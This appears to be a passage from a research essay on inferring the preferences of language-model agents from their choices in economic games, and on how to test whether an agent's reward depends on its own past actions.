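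Abels and colleagues don't report the fitted values of $b$ or compare the full model with the same model with $b$ set to zero, so their results can't show how much the models' previous actions mattered. They could make this comparison with their existing data. Previous actions might matter more in ordinary agent tasks, because these games lasted at most five rounds and the prompts left out the models' earlier explanations.

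### Prediction and transfer

The researchers used 500 scenarios for each game and tested the fitted model on scenarios it hadn't seen. They also gave the language models 24 sets of instructions about what to value, such as caring only about the environment, so they could compare the inferred weights with the instructed ones.

The two broadly agreed, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but there were large exceptions. When the instructions were to care only about the environment, the inferred $\theta_{env}$ averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

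These departures seem to be more than estimation errors. The inferred weights predicted new choices better than the instructed weights did, even when the researchers refitted everything else, including $b$. The full model also predicted choices better than one that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect choices.

When applied to other games without refitting, the fitted preferences and behavioral parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences did. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's choices in the common-pool dilemma, and predictions of Muse's choices in the public goods game based on its choices in the common-pool dilemma.

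This is evidence that a utility over outcomes captures something stable in the models' choices. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are state-based, because every version compared used a utility over outcomes, and a history-dependent utility might have predicted better. The transferred model also included $b$, so part of its success could come from a habit that carries over between games.

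### When choices don't reveal what a model values or believes

Abels and colleagues also tested the models on 15 tasks for measuring preferences, some already used in economics and psychology and others new but similar. Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own in these tasks. In the games, they gave their partner's money almost no weight, and they gave the environment less weight than in the tasks.

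Poor planning can't fully explain the gap. Preferences fitted to the tasks underestimated how much money the models would keep for themselves even in the last round, when there was no future to plan for. The models may have different preferences in different contexts, or the wording may have affected their choices. Each game had only one description, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

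Mistaken beliefs can also look like preferences. Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player. A selfish model loses 0.4 tokens on each token it contributes, but if its partner will copy the contribution in the next round, it gets 0.8 from that and comes out ahead. In the last round, the partner has no chance to copy it. A selfish model that wrongly expected a further return would still contribute, and an observer who assumed that it understood the rules would infer that it cared about its partner.

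The prompts included the partner's rule, and the analysis assumes that the models used it. Asking a model what its partner will do next would test whether it can state the rule, but the model might answer correctly and still not use the rule when choosing its contribution. A better check is to change the partner's rule at random and see whether the model's contributions change as much as they should.

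Reading a model's internal activity has a related limitation. A pattern in that activity might track how good an outcome is without affecting the model's choice. Something similar happened with OLMo 2 7B, whose activity distinguished good deeds from neutral ones even though the deeds barely changed what it chose.

### Comparing rewards with and without memory

None of these studies directly compares Markov and non-Markovian rewards on a trained language-model agent. Ke and colleagues made that comparison for mice. Abels and colleagues studied language models but gave them all a utility over outcomes.

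The half-built bridge could serve for such a comparison. Suppose an agent has just poured concrete, and the next step toward finishing is to order steel. A tester compares its choices with those of a fresh copy that has the same site, money and forecast but no record of earlier work. Four candidate models make different predictions:

| Candidate model | Predicted effect of the agent's record of its own work |
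|---|---|
| Markov reward | None |
| Markov reward and a habit of repeating actions | More likely to pour concrete again |
| Penalty for abandoning its own project | More likely to order steel |
| Markov reward, with beliefs that depend on the record | More likely to order steel, but only if the record makes it more hopeful |

The tester would assign the records at random, fit all four candidates to the agent's choices in some projects, and use them to predict its choices in others. Each candidate should receive the same information, and that information should not include the action to be predicted. The tester can separate the last two candidates by randomly varying the forecast in the prompt. This shows how strongly the agent's choices respond to the forecast, and so how much more optimistic the record would have to make the agent to explain the extra persistence.

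Before testing a real model, the tester should simulate four agents, one of each kind, and check that the method identifies them correctly. The check matters most for the agent with a Markov reward, because a method that wrongly finds a history-dependent reward in that agent would probably find one in a language model too, whatever the model's preferences.
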